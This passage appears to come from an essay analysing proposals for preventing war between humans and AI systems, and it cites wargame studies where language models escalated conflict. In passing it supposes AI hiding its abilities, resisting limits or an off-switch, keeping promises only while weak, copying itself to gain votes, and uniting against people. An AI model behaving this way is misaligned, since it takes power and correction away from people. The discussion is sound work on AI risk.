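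Payne had no human players for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the game. He cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But he also describes an earlier tournament of his own, with nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, even when they lost heavily by cooperating. Language models evidently don't have one fixed attitude to conflict, and what they do depends a lot on the rules.

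### Whether the remedies fit the causes

Goldstein suggests better tests of AI abilities, wargames, and research into how AI systems reach their decisions. These would reduce disagreement about who would win, provided the AI accepted the results and had not hidden its abilities. They would do nothing about a coming shift in power and might make it more dangerous, because a reliable test showing that people would lose a war two years from now would be an argument for fighting now. Learning more about Hitler similarly strengthened the argument for fighting in Britain.

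Slowing the growth of AI abilities would deal with power shifts more directly and allow time for testing. Goldstein recommends limiting how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. The limits would have to bind rival companies and governments, which have strong reasons to cheat. A capable AI might also resist them, as it might resist an off-switch. People could impose limits much more easily before any AI could object, because they would not need its agreement.

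Early commitments are harder to judge. If people kept small promises to AI systems that had no means of punishing them, later systems would have some reason to trust them. A weak AI that keeps its contracts gives people much less reassurance, because an AI that planned to break them once it was strong would also keep them while it was weak.

Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic politics, because democracies almost never fight one another. But that evidence comes from countries where each voter is one person. An AI that could copy itself might become a million voters overnight, and people could then lose power permanently through an election, as they could through a war.

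Once the AI no longer needed human workers, people would probably have to rely on a third party to enforce any promise it had made earlier, as outside powers do when they guarantee civil-war settlements. Goldstein recommends building AI systems in a wide range of designs so that they would find it harder to unite against people. Some of these systems might then be willing to act as guarantors, but people would have to give them a reason to do so.
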